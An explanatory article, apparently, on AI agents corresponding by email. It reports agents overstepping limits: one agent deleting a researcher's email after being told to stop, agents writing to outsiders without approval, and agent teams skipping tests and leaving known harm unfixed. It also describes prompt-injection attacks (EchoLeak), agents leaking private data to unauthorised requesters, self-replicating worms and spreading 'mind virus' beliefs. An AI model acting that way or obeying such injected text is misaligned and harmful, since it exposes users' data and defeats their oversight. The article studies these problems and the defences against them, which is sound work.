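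*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also known as EchoLeak, that an outsider could exploit by sending an employee one harmless-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, text in the email could make Copilot include that information in its answer in a form that the browser passed on without the employee clicking anything. The attack was possible even though Copilot already had a filter for prompt injection.

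Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the problem, customers don't need to do anything, and nobody had exploited it. The leak didn't depend on Copilot sending any mail, so an agent that can only read and summarise isn't automatically safe.

### A refused number and a forwarded email

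A stranger's request can also steer an agent without any hidden text. In their third case study, Shapira and colleagues set up an agent called Jarvis to manage the mailbox of an invented owner, Danny. They planted emails containing Danny's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details. A researcher whom Danny had never authorised then contacted Jarvis on Discord.

Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number in the email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it supplied it with all three kinds of private data intact. The researcher had mentioned an urgent deadline and begun with a harmless-sounding request for a list of recent messages. Jarvis first listed six emails, then all 18 when the researcher asked it to check.

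The agent seems to have reacted to what the request named and overlooked what the answer would contain. Dana's agent could make the same mistake by refusing to say which colleagues have allergies, then forwarding a catering thread that names them. Another agent in the study, Ash, gave an outsider the senders and subjects of 124 emails, then the full text of nine. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and didn't estimate how often agents fail this way.

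### What a second agent adds

An out-of-office program that ignores RFC 3834 and repeats the message it answers can deliver a spammer's text to somebody's mailbox. Similarly, if Lee's agent quotes or forwards a stranger's text, Dana's agent may act on it and pass it on.

Forwarded text also arrives from an address the recipient is more likely to trust. Microsoft warns that harmful mail an agent sends for its user passes the usual checks for forged senders, because the account is genuine. In the *ClawSafety* (2026) tests, agents rejected every request from an unknown address, while requests for data succeeded most often when they came from a manager or team lead. Dana's agent might therefore ignore a stranger's request but comply when Lee's agent forwards it.

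A forwarded email can lead an agent to act without approval even when there is no attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwarded an outside email and asked the agent to do one thing it was allowed to do and another that meant writing to the outsider without approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user added that all external mail needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

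### Messages that copy themselves

A message spreads by itself if it makes each agent include the same text in its own mail. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated this with email assistants that retrieve old messages to help them write new ones. They called their self-copying message Morris II.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five emails from an affected assistant affected another assistant. At that rate, an assistant that sends more than five such emails to different mailboxes affects more than one other assistant on average. Over 20 steps, the text kept copying itself and doing its harm nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini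 1.5 Pro. These were laboratory results, and the analysis cites no such outbreak on public email.

More recent experiments use agents with wider powers. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw agents through chat channels, web pages and add-ons. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models and spread through up to five steps. OpenClaw's isolated mode stopped it completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports three-step chains in three agent frameworks. After the first message, the agents' own scheduled check-ins kept the chains going.

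OpenAI has found similar behaviour in simulated email. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that GPT-Red, the company's internal system for finding such weaknesses, discovered injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist this kind of copying.

### Ideas that agents adopt and pass on

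Text can also spread because it persuades agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies goals and beliefs that make an agent recruit others. The agents in the study exchanged direct messages, not email. The researchers started with candidate texts, had a language model rewrite them, and kept the versions that spread best.

The first experiment put six agents on a shared programming project. One was instructed to spread a belief and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief by the end. Concern for whales spread more easily than the idea that AI should dominate people. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted the idea of AI dominance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which had to recruit the rest, the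 beliefs rarely spread.

The second experiment is closer to strangers exchanging email. Agents met in pairs, sent each other a few messages and then remembered only what they had saved from the conversation in files. The texts now asked for an action, such as creating a file with an advertisement or running an unknown program. The first agent infected 61% of those it met.

Whether the new agent infected others depended on where it had saved the text. In 88% of cases it had used the file of standing instructions that it loads whenever it starts, and 55% of the next meetings then led to another infection. When the text was in another file, the figure was 17%, mostly because the agent never raised the subject. The weighted average is about 50%, so such a text could keep spreading if each infected agent met more than two others. An email agent that can rewrite its own standing instructions has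 the same weakness.

Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and warned its partner, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do spread the texts less, often because the work distracted them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the danger real but limited. Their method failed to produce texts that spread through a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. They also searched Moltbook, a real network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such texts, but none was very successful.

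### Defences and what they cost

In the paired experiment, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. The protection held even when the researchers bred new texts to defeat it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text. A warning takes almost no effort to add, but it works only if the model follows it, and this one covered only self-spreading text.

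*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) compared defences that rely less on the model's judgement. It used AgentDojo, a test that simulates email, banking, chat and travel tasks. The table gives averages for three small or older models under the test's standard attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 54.0% | 41.7% |
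| Marking outside text (Spotlighting) | 28.3% | 52.8% | 40.3% |
| Filter for injected text | 6.0% | 33.2% | 23.0% |
| Choosing permitted sources before reading (ROPE) | 0.5% | 39.5% | 34.5% |
| Checking where each action goes (SPILLWAY) | 0% | 52.2% | 47.4% |

ROPE partly separates reading from acting. Before the agent opens any mail, a model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply details such as an address. An ordinary program then enforces that decision. A stranger's email can't change the decision, which was made before the agent read it. But the agent also completes fewer tasks, because people often don't know in advance where the right address will be.

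Complete separation would make Dana's agent useless for the lunch order, since it has to learn the price and the deadline from Lee. As a compromise, one model can read the email and fill in a form with fields for the quantity, price and dates, and a second agent can act on the form without seeing the email. The form has no field for a request to forward Dana's mail, but it can still contain a false deadline.

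SPILLWAY checks each recipient just before the agent acts. It allows an address that the user named or that arrived in a field such as From. With a few exceptions, it blocks an address that appears in the text of a message. It also removes text that matches known attack patterns. Lim and colleagues left out that step on only one model, and the recipient check still stopped every attack there.

This protects Dana better than Lee. Dana's agent could have a list with only Lee's address on it, but Lee's agent has to answer strangers, and a stranger's own address arrives in the From field. Lim and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker was the sender. Only one attack worked on an undefended agent, and SPILLWAY blocked it, but one case is too few to show much. Lee would be safer if the agent could see only the current customer's thread and the firm's price list while it writes. If Jarvis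 had worked that way, Danny's emails would have been out of reach.

Limits on recipients don't stop harmful text from travelling between permitted contacts. If a stranger's text gets into a reply from Lee's agent to Dana, the reply still passes the check because Dana is a permitted recipient. Stopping that requires a limit on content, such as a rule that agents never forward mail or quote earlier messages unless a person tells them to.

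Nobody seems to have tested that rule by itself, but the spreading experiments suggest it would help. Zhang and colleagues found that chains weakened mainly because models reworded the text as they passed it on. In *Mind Viruses*, the texts that lasted usually included instructions to copy them exactly. A reply written only from the fields of an order form would have little room for such a copy.

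This causes little trouble while the thread has only two parties, because Dana's mailbox still holds her earlier messages and the References field identifies them. But if she adds a colleague halfway through, the colleague will see "200 lunches at £9, confirm by 7 May" without the discussion that led to it, and somebody will have to forward the earlier messages.

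## How mail can show that an agent sent it and who is responsible

If Dana gets forty messages in an hour from Lee's address, she needs to know whether software sent them and who can stop it. The Auto-Submitted field can help show that software sent them, but its values don't identify the person or firm behind the software. Replying to Lee's address may not help, since the agent that sent the messages may also read the complaints.

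Many programs don't add the `Auto-Submitted` field at all. In *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default*, developers of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, discussed setting it to `auto-generated` in all the mail their users' applications send. One developer doubted that this value suited such a wide variety of messages. Another obstacle is that many commercial mail-sending services remove header fields they don't allow, and some reject the whole message. Any new field would face the same problem.

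The official registry of header fields is also out of date. Its entry for Auto-Submitted cites only RFC 3834, although a later standard, RFC 5436, describes the field in more detail. Gondwana (2026), in *Header Field Registry Maintenance*, proposes adding the missing reference and admits that an earlier version of the proposal classified the field wrongly.

### Who sends a draft that Dana approved?

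Suppose Dana's agent writes the acceptance of Lee's offer, and Dana presses "send". On one reading, this is a person's message, because the mark in RFC 3834 is meant for mail that nobody submitted by hand. The mark is also meant to prevent loops, and a loop can't continue here unless Dana clicks. Marking the message could keep Dana from learning that Lee is away, because an out-of-office program that follows the rules would not answer it. A replying agent that follows them would ignore her acceptance.

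On the other reading, the message is the program's, because the agent chose the words and perhaps also decided that a reply was needed. If Dana approves nine drafts in ten without reading them, R is still 0.9 at her end, and her clicks only slow the thread down. Lee may also want to know that software wrote the promise to send final numbers on 10 May.

The first reading fits the standard better, because the field describes how a message was submitted, not who wrote it. But then an approved draft looks the same as a message Dana typed, so the value `no` could mislead Lee about who wrote the message, even though it would accurately describe how it was sent.

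*AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2026) proposes a field for web pages that gives the degree of AI involvement. A similar field for email could show whether a person or an AI sent an AI-written message, but not whether the person had read the draft.

### The Agent-of field

*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026) proposes two header fields that would name the people responsible for an agent. Both authors work at Google and published the draft on 19 June 2026.

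The first field, Agent-of, shows that an agent sent the message and lists the email addresses of the people responsible for the agent. A team can use one shared address. If an agent creates another agent, the new one should get the same list. For example, if Dana's agent set up a coworker agent for the lunch order, mail from that agent would still name Dana.

The second field, Agent-attribution, is for software to read. It contains labelled data in JSON format, encoded as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It could describe a more complicated arrangement, for example that Dana runs the agent but the finance office must approve orders above £1,000. The draft doesn't define any labels yet, but a public registry is expected to list them later. If a message has both fields, the receiving software should combine the lists of people named in them.

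A request from Dana's agent might look like this:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=agents.office.example; s=k1;
  h=from:to:subject:message-id:agent-of:agent-attribution;
  bh=(hash of the body); b=(signature)
From: Lunch agent <lunch@agents.office.example>
To: Lee's Catering <orders@lee-catering.example>
Subject: Lunch for 200 on 14 May
Message-ID: <a41@agents.office.example>
Agent-of: Dana <dana@office.example>
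Agent-attribution: eyJvd25lciI6ImRhbmFAb2ZmaWNlLmV4YW1wbGUifQ==
```

The last line decodes to `{"owner":"dana@office.example"}`, where "owner" is an invented label. Chuang and Gustafsson call Agent-of human-readable, but Lee would see it only if the mail program displayed it.

The draft specification is less clear about emails that an agent writes and a person approves. Its definition of Agent-of covers messages that an agent "sent", which would exclude an email that the agent wrote but Dana sent. But its security section describes the field as a claim that the "creator" of the email is an agent, which would include that email.

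### What the DKIM signature proves

Anyone can type a name into a header field, so the proposal relies on DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), an existing way for the owner of a domain to sign outgoing mail. It works in three steps:

1. Dana's company creates a pair of keys. Its mail server keeps the private key, and the company publishes the public key in the Domain Name System, the directory that computers use to look up domains.
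2. For each message, the server calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the body. It then uses the private key to sign that hash together with the header fields listed after `h=`.
3. Lee's server finds the domain after `d=`, looks up the public key and checks the signature. If somebody has changed the text or a listed field on the way, the check fails.

A DKIM signature can cover any field. It shows that nobody altered the field after signing, but not that the field's contents are true. For example, one message from Levine (2025), in *Structured Email and AI Agents*, a discussion on an IETF mailing list, contains the made-up field "Cleverness: minimal", which both of its DKIM signatures cover. A signed Agent-of field likewise doesn't prove who runs an agent.

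Under the proposal, senders should sign the new fields. Receivers that use these fields must check that a valid signature covers them, because someone handling the message in transit could add a field missing from the `h=` list without breaking the signature.

Receivers must also check that the domain of each responsible person's address matches the signing domain. The test comes from DMARC, a standard for detecting forged senders. Its "relaxed" form accepts different subdomains of one organisation, so a signature from `agents.office.example` matches `dana@office.example`. A stranger signing from another organisation's domain could not name Dana as the responsible person and pass the check. The rule would suit Google's coworker agents, whose addresses end in @agents.company.com.

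Still, the rule only requires the domains to match, so a colleague's agent could name Dana unless the company's mail server prevented it. The rule also causes trouble for a freelancer who uses Gmail and rents an agent with an address at another company. The agent can't name the Gmail address, so the freelancer needs a second address at the agent's domain.

Legitimate mail can also fail a DKIM check, because a mailing list may modify a message and so break its signature (Chuang, 2024, *Identifying Email Forwarding*). If Dana's agent wrote to such a list, the subscribers' software could not rely on the Agent-of field. A successor, DKIM2, is in development, and Chuang and Gustafsson want receivers to use its results where they are available. According to *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), the new signature also covers details of how the message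 was transmitted.

### What the proposal leaves out

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It has experimental status and is not a standard. It expires on 21 December 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December.

Its authors warn that the field doesn't show that a message is trustworthy. It contains two claims, that an agent created the message and that certain people are responsible for it, and each recipient has to judge whether they are true. A fraudster could register a domain, sign every message correctly and name an invented person at that domain as responsible.

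The draft also has no rule for stopping loops. Two agents could keep thanking each other forever, with a valid Agent-of field on every message. The rule attached to Auto-Submitted would stop such a loop, but it would also stop the negotiations that Agent-of allows. A developer could add a rule, such as a limit of five turns when the other side's messages have the field and a higher limit when they don't. People would then get more turns, but so would an agent that omits the field.

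Chuang and Gustafsson expect recipients to use the Agent-of address to ask a responsible person to stop a misbehaving agent. But if Dana's agent works in her own mailbox, From and Agent-of contain the same address, so Lee's complaint arrives as one more message for the agent to answer. Dana needs either a separate address for complaints or a rule that keeps the agent away from them.

### Does email need another field?

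IETF participants had argued about this ten months earlier on the mailing list of a group that works on structured email. *Structured Email* (Happel, 2025), the group's main draft, specifies how to include a machine-readable version of a message's content in the message.

On 25 August 2025, Sobieski (2025) asked the group how people's AI assistants could write to each other. One suggestion was to give each assistant a special address, such as `bob.smith/ai@company.com` for Bob Smith's. The other was to add new fields, including From-Agent and To-Agent, so that the recipient's software could put agent mail in a separate folder and mark it as read.

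Levine, an editor of the current DMARC standard, saw no need for either. An agent could read the incoming mail, answer what it could and move those messages to an "Already Handled" folder. If it couldn't do that, Levine would "look for a better agent". Levine later pointed out that people have used scripts to handle mail for decades, with programs such as procmail and maildrop.

Richardson (2025) agreed that ordinary sorting would work, but wanted shared conventions on what to sort by, because without them people could not easily choose an agent from a company other than their mail provider. Richardson suggested one field to show that an agent had created a message and another to direct replies to a particular agent, and added that a human secretary should be able to use them too. In response, Sobieski proposed an "Attention" field, modelled on the "ATTN:" line on an envelope. The field could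 name a person or an agent.

Levine suggested using Sender instead, a field email has had for decades. If an assistant sends a message for a boss, From can contain the boss's address and Sender the assistant's. Richardson accepted that this could work, but worried that other software might start using Sender for its own checks. Levine replied that the Sender address should be a working one, so that the recipient could answer either the boss or the assistant.

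Levine makes a good case about sorting mail, which took up most of the discussion, but a weaker one about disclosure, because "Bob's assistant" in the Sender field could be a person or a program. The table compares the options.

| Marking | Does it show that software sent the message? | Does it name a responsible person? |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Submitted | Yes | No |
| Sender | No | Yes, if From has that person's address |
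| From-Agent (suggested in 2025) | Yes | Yes, if From has that person's address |
| Agent-of (2026 draft) | Yes | Yes |
| A sentence in the message | Yes | Only if the agent includes a name |

The group has kept working on structured email. The IETF list shows new drafts in early November 2026, including one on structured vacation notices. No subject line on the list from June to early November mentions Agent-of.

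### Using email only to find the other agent

Sobieski also wanted agents to make first contact by email. Dana's agent would email Lee's to ask how to continue over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for direct communication between AI agents. People already have each other's email addresses, so they wouldn't need a new directory of agents. Levine replied that nothing was stopping Sobieski from doing this.

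A structured protocol could solve several of the problems in the lunch order, depending on its design. It could label each message as an offer, a counter-offer or an acceptance, as in Liu's bargaining tests, so nobody would have to interpret "Sounds good, let's go with that". It could also put the 7 May deadline in its own field. Once both sides had marked the order as complete, a thank-you note would not reopen it. The agents would also have no reason to add greetings and compliments.

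Other problems would remain. Dana's agent could reveal her £10 limit in a price field as easily as in a sentence. Any free-text field, such as "special requests", could still contain a prompt injection. A fraudster could also pose as Lee in the first email and invite Dana's agent to connect to the wrong system, so the agent should accept the invitation only if it can confirm that Lee sent it.

Moving away from email can also make an agreement harder to read later. Both mailboxes keep the full text of an email, but a direct exchange may leave Dana with only her agent's log, or with nothing if somebody deletes the agent. The agents could solve this by emailing both people the final terms. If Lee has only an ordinary mailbox, the agents can't switch.

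Structured email is a compromise that keeps the record in the mailbox, but it creates a risk that a message's text and data won't match. If Lee's offer lists £9 in the text and £9.50 in the data, Dana will read £9 and her agent may accept £9.50.

### Agents that introduce themselves

Some agents already disclose what they are in the text of their messages. Schneier published two such emails on 2 September in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). In the first, an agent called Tenner introduced itself as "an autonomous Claude instance". It said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and that its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity or to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

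Tenner complained that websites blocked it whether or not it admitted to being an AI, and concluded that "There is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled". If that is right, agents have little reason to be open. But the email didn't name anyone responsible for Tenner, so its openness gave Schneier nobody to contact except the agent. Tenner also wrote that it had set up its own mail server without buying a domain, and that other servers had accepted six of its seven messages. (Schneier published the emails without checking these claims, and called them "vaguely coherent".)

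The second email's author said only near the end that it was an AI agent. It identified itself with the domain `agentatwork.xyz` but sent the email through `moltpass.club`, explaining that most mail providers rejected messages from its own server. If the agent had named a responsible person at `agentatwork.xyz` but only `moltpass.club` had signed the message, Chuang and Gustafsson's rules would have required the recipient's software to disregard the name.

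Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes a more polished example. On 8 September 2026, "Christopher", an agent on a service called iLands, sent Kgomo a sales pitch offering to write a short memo about the market for Kgomo's publishing tool. The agent said in the third paragraph that it was an AI, and a footer repeated this. Kgomo still couldn't tell whether a person had decided to make contact or who would be responsible for the exchange.

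Human oversight of one step in an agent's work can mislead people about the other steps. Kgomo describes an email to the researcher Toby Ord from an agent that called itself a journalist and said a human operator reviewed its decisions about what to publish. Kgomo points out that this doesn't mean anybody had approved the email.

Kgomo proposes that an agent should disclose four things: that it is an agent, whose authority it has, what that authority allows, and how to reach someone who can stop it. Agent-of would show that the sender is an agent and, at best, whose authority it has and whom to contact. Agent-attribution could state what that authority allows once somebody defines the labels. A plain notice can already cover the first three points, as in "This message comes from Dana's AI agent, which cannot place orders." Adding Dana's phone number would cover the fourth.

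### What EU law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply with this and the other duties in Article 50 of the Act. When the Commission approved the text in July, it said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, but this did not delay the duties.

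The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists AI agents among the systems covered by the duty to give notice. The duty doesn't cover simple rule-based answers, so an ordinary out-of-office program needs no notice. The interaction must also be direct. The duty probably applies if Dana's agent writes to Lee by itself, but probably not if Dana approves the draft and sends it, because Lee is then arguably dealing with Dana.

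According to the trade site emailexpert, an example in the guidelines says that a message an AI agent generates for a person should have an AI notice at the top. The site also reports that labels for AI-generated content must appear on the content itself and not only in metadata, so a hidden Agent-of field would not be enough. Tenner's first sentence would meet the standard in the example, but Christopher's disclosure came too late in the message. Neither disclosure would have to name a responsible person, because the duty is only to reveal the AI.

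The Act also requires suppliers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a way that software can detect. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these systems had an extension until 2 December 2026, so the marking rule is only days old. The rule exempts tools that only help with standard editing. Correcting Dana's spelling should qualify, but expanding her 13 words to 83 may not.

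If Dana and Lee are both in England, the Act may not cover their exchange, though a company that sells the same agent in the EU might add the notice for everyone. When an agent reads the mail, the notice may never reach a person. Lee's agent could summarize the message as "request for 200 lunches, 14 May", and Lee would not learn that an agent had sent it unless the mail program displayed the notice separately.

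## What human review at one end or both prevents

A send gate gives someone the chance to stop a message before it goes out. An AI notice doesn't, though Lee can learn from it that software sent the message. Dana can put a gate on her agent's mail and Lee can put one on the firm's, but neither controls the other's. The table shows how each arrangement affects the lunch order.

| | Loops | Length | The 7 May deadline | The agreement |
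|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Run at machine speed | Nobody cuts anything | Can vanish unseen | Can form with nobody reading it |
| Gate at Dana's end | Two messages per click | Dana can cut her agent's messages | Dana sees it if she opens the offer | Dana can stop the acceptance |
| Gate at Lee's end | Two messages per click | Lee can cut the firm's messages | Lee can notice that Dana's reply names a later date | Lee can stop the offer or the confirmation |
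| Gates at both ends | One message per click | Each can cut their own side's messages | Either may notice the problem | Both must click, but neither must read |

If only Dana reviews her agent's drafts, Lee's agent still answers within seconds, but the next reply from Dana's agent waits for her approval. If she reviews drafts five times a day and approves one in this thread each time, the thread grows by at most ten messages a day, compared with the 2,880 that two out-of-office programs could exchange.

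Dana may also end the loop. Suppose she reads 30% of the drafts, deletes any needless ones among them and approves the rest unread. After a needless message from Lee's agent, the thread continues for an average of

2 × 0.7/0.3 ≈ 4.7 messages

A turn limit would end the loop without Dana's help, but even a careless approver is quite useful here. Each new draft gives her another chance to notice the loop, whereas she has only one chance to catch a problem in an acceptance.

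Gates are less effective at keeping messages short. People in the phone experiment seldom edited the full drafts they accepted, and Dana's gate can't shorten what Lee's agent writes.

The lost deadline is even harder to catch, because a draft contains only information the agent already has. "We accept, final numbers on Monday 10 May" looks fine to Dana unless she also opens Lee's offer. Lee knows the firm's terms and is more likely to see the problem, but only by reading Dana's reply, because the draft awaiting Lee's approval may just read "All confirmed for the 14th, thank you!"

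### The chance that nobody reads

Suppose that a person with a gate reads a given message in full with probability p, and that nobody on a side without a gate does. If both sides have gates and the two people read independently, the chance that neither reads the message in full is (1 − p)².

| | p = 0.7 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 100% |
| Gate at one end | 30% | 70% |
| Gates at both ends | 9% | 49% |

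An agreement takes at least two messages, an offer and an acceptance. If a person at each end independently reads each message with probability 0.7, the chance that at least one of the two messages is read by neither person is 1 − 0.91², or 17%. If the probability is 0.3, the chance is 74%. A shared understanding requires both people to read the same message, and the chance that both read a particular message is 49% at the higher probability and 9% at the lower.

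Independence is doubtful, because Dana and Lee are looking at the same text. Suppose each reads 90% of short messages and 50% of long ones, and half the messages are long. The average is still 70%, but both skip a short message 1% of the time and a long one 25% of the time, which makes 13% overall. In general, if both people's reading rates vary together from message to message,

chance that neither reads = (1 − average p)² + variance of p

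In the example, the variance adds 4 percentage points. If Dana and Lee always skipped the same messages, the chance would be 30%, and the second gate would add nothing. Conditions are also easiest to overlook in long messages, so message inflation weakens both gates at once.

A second gate can make things worse if each person relies on the other. If Dana reads 70% of messages when hers is the only gate, nobody reads the other 30%. Once Lee has a gate too, each might relax and read only 40%, and the share that nobody reads rises to 36%. The second gate helps only if each reads more than about 45%.

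Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something like it among AI agents that worked together. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program could not both catch nearly every case and keep costs down, so the agents had to weigh one against the other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the program one agent built alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points.

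In the sepsis task, the teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix harm they had found. These behaviours statistically accounted for most of the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety document with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

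The study covered teams of Claude agents with a shared goal. It did not cover people approving drafts, or correspondents, who want different things and have no common manager, so it can't show how much Dana and Lee would relax. They could still use the same remedy by agreeing that one named person checks the final terms against the offer.

### What people do with the drafts

The closest evidence on real correspondence comes from hospitals, where clinicians review AI drafts of messages to patients. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only about a quarter of all the replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live trials seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use.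 Time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details can leave doctors with more editing.

These reviewers had medical training and good reason to be careful. Their review seems to have worked as a safeguard, but it took up much of the time that the drafts were supposed to save. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes another drawback. At a New York health system, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that were never answered. An email agent that does this fills its principal's queue with drafts nobody needs.

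Other approvers are less strict. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of its permission requests, though most of these are probably safe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, or 32% excluding a phone call to confirm a flight, which most people thought reasonable.

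Some people avoid the problem by refusing the drafts. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes testing assistants from several companies and always declining their offers to write replies. He wants to know what goes out under his name, so he would have to review every draft, which he finds tedious. But he has largely stopped checking his inbox and lets the agents decide which messages he needs to see. Reviewing outgoing mail doesn't catch mistakes in that selection. If an agent fails to mention Lee's offer, Dana has no draft to approve and may miss the deadline.

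### Gates in Gmail and AgentMail

Google appears to be adding a human review step to Gmail. In October, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* that the Gmail app's code contained text for an unreleased feature. Users could hand a suggested task to Gemini, which would mark it "Needs your input" if it lacked information and "Ready for Review" when it had finished. Gemini would wait for confirmation before sending any email. The labels don't show how much of the original thread the user would see when asked to confirm. Gangwar warns that features found this way may never be released.

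AgentMail, which sells mailboxes for agents, recommends holding only some messages for human review. In the company's guide *Human-in-the-Loop Agents*, Perera builds an agent whose language model writes each reply and flags any risks, such as a sensitive topic or a promise the business can't take back. An ordinary program then sends the reply, or holds it as a draft if the model raised a flag or the recipient isn't a known contact. In a three-email demonstration, the agent answered a routine question by itself and held its replies about a refund and a permanent fee waiver.

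If Dana were a new customer, this program would hold Lee's offer. If she were a known contact, the program would hold it only if the model flagged its own promise, so the offer would be sent if the model failed to classify £9 a lunch as a promise. The demonstration's review queue also prints only the first 160 characters of each draft. In Lee's offer, those characters end just after "provided that", so Lee would see the price without the condition unless he opened the full draft.

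The program has one clear advantage over a written instruction, which an agent can ignore. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting her email and continued after she told it to stop. Perera suggests giving the drafting program an access key that lets it create drafts but not send them.

Perera also advises letting the agent send more kinds of reply by itself once reviewers consistently approve them unchanged. That is risky if the reviewers have stopped reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so permission systems should not treat it as a stable preference. The paper draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Before removing a review step, Lee could put a wrong date in a few test drafts and see whether anyone corrects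 it.

### Stopping only the messages that commit someone

A narrower gate would hold a message for review only if it creates a commitment. In the lunch order, it would hold Lee's offer, Dana's acceptance and Lee's confirmation, and let Dana's request and the closing thanks through. Reviewers would have far fewer drafts to read, but the gate would no longer prevent polite loops, so the agents would still need a turn limit.

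The agent first has to recognise a commitment. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a detector for promises that a chat agent makes about its own later actions, such as "I will remind you tomorrow". When it flagged a reply, human annotators agreed 94% of the time, but it found only 69% of the replies with such promises. By design, it also ignores emails drafted for a user and acceptances of offers, which are what Dana's gate has to catch.

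"Sounds good, let's go with that" commits Dana only because of the message before it, so a check that reads each draft without that message will probably miss the commitment. A simple rule would be to hold every reply to a message that contains a price, whatever the reply says. The rule would also hold "Thanks, I'll check with Dana", but that mistake would do little harm.

Yan tested a classifier that sorted an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money. It failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it sent doubtful cases to the user, these figures became 11% and 7%. No one has measured such rates for commitments in email, so the table uses Yan's figures only as an illustration. It assumes that Dana's agent writes 100 drafts, of which 10 create commitments.

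| What Dana's gate stops | Share of held drafts she reads | Drafts held | Commitments sent unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft | 30% | 100 | 7.0 |
| Apparent commitments | 30% | 12 | 7.4 |
| Apparent commitments | 70% | 12 | 4.0 |
| Apparent commitments and doubtful cases | 70% | 15 | 3.8 |

The narrower gate does slightly worse if Dana reads no more carefully than before, but better once she reads more than about 35% of the held drafts. That seems likely when she has 12 drafts to review instead of 100, but Yan's results don't support it. People who saw only 10 requests, because a model had approved the other actions, allowed 46% of those that went beyond the task, compared with 40% for people who saw all 18. However, the whole session took about 11 minutes, too short to test the fatigue of a long working day.

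Holding doubtful cases adds nine false alarms for each extra commitment it catches. That is worthwhile if missing a commitment is worse than making nine needless checks. Missing a £1,800 order could easily be worse, but missing a promise to send a menu probably isn't.

### What the approver should see

Most approval requests in current products show a bare command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That is often too little information to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report, which looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent built it from the raw invoices.

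They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
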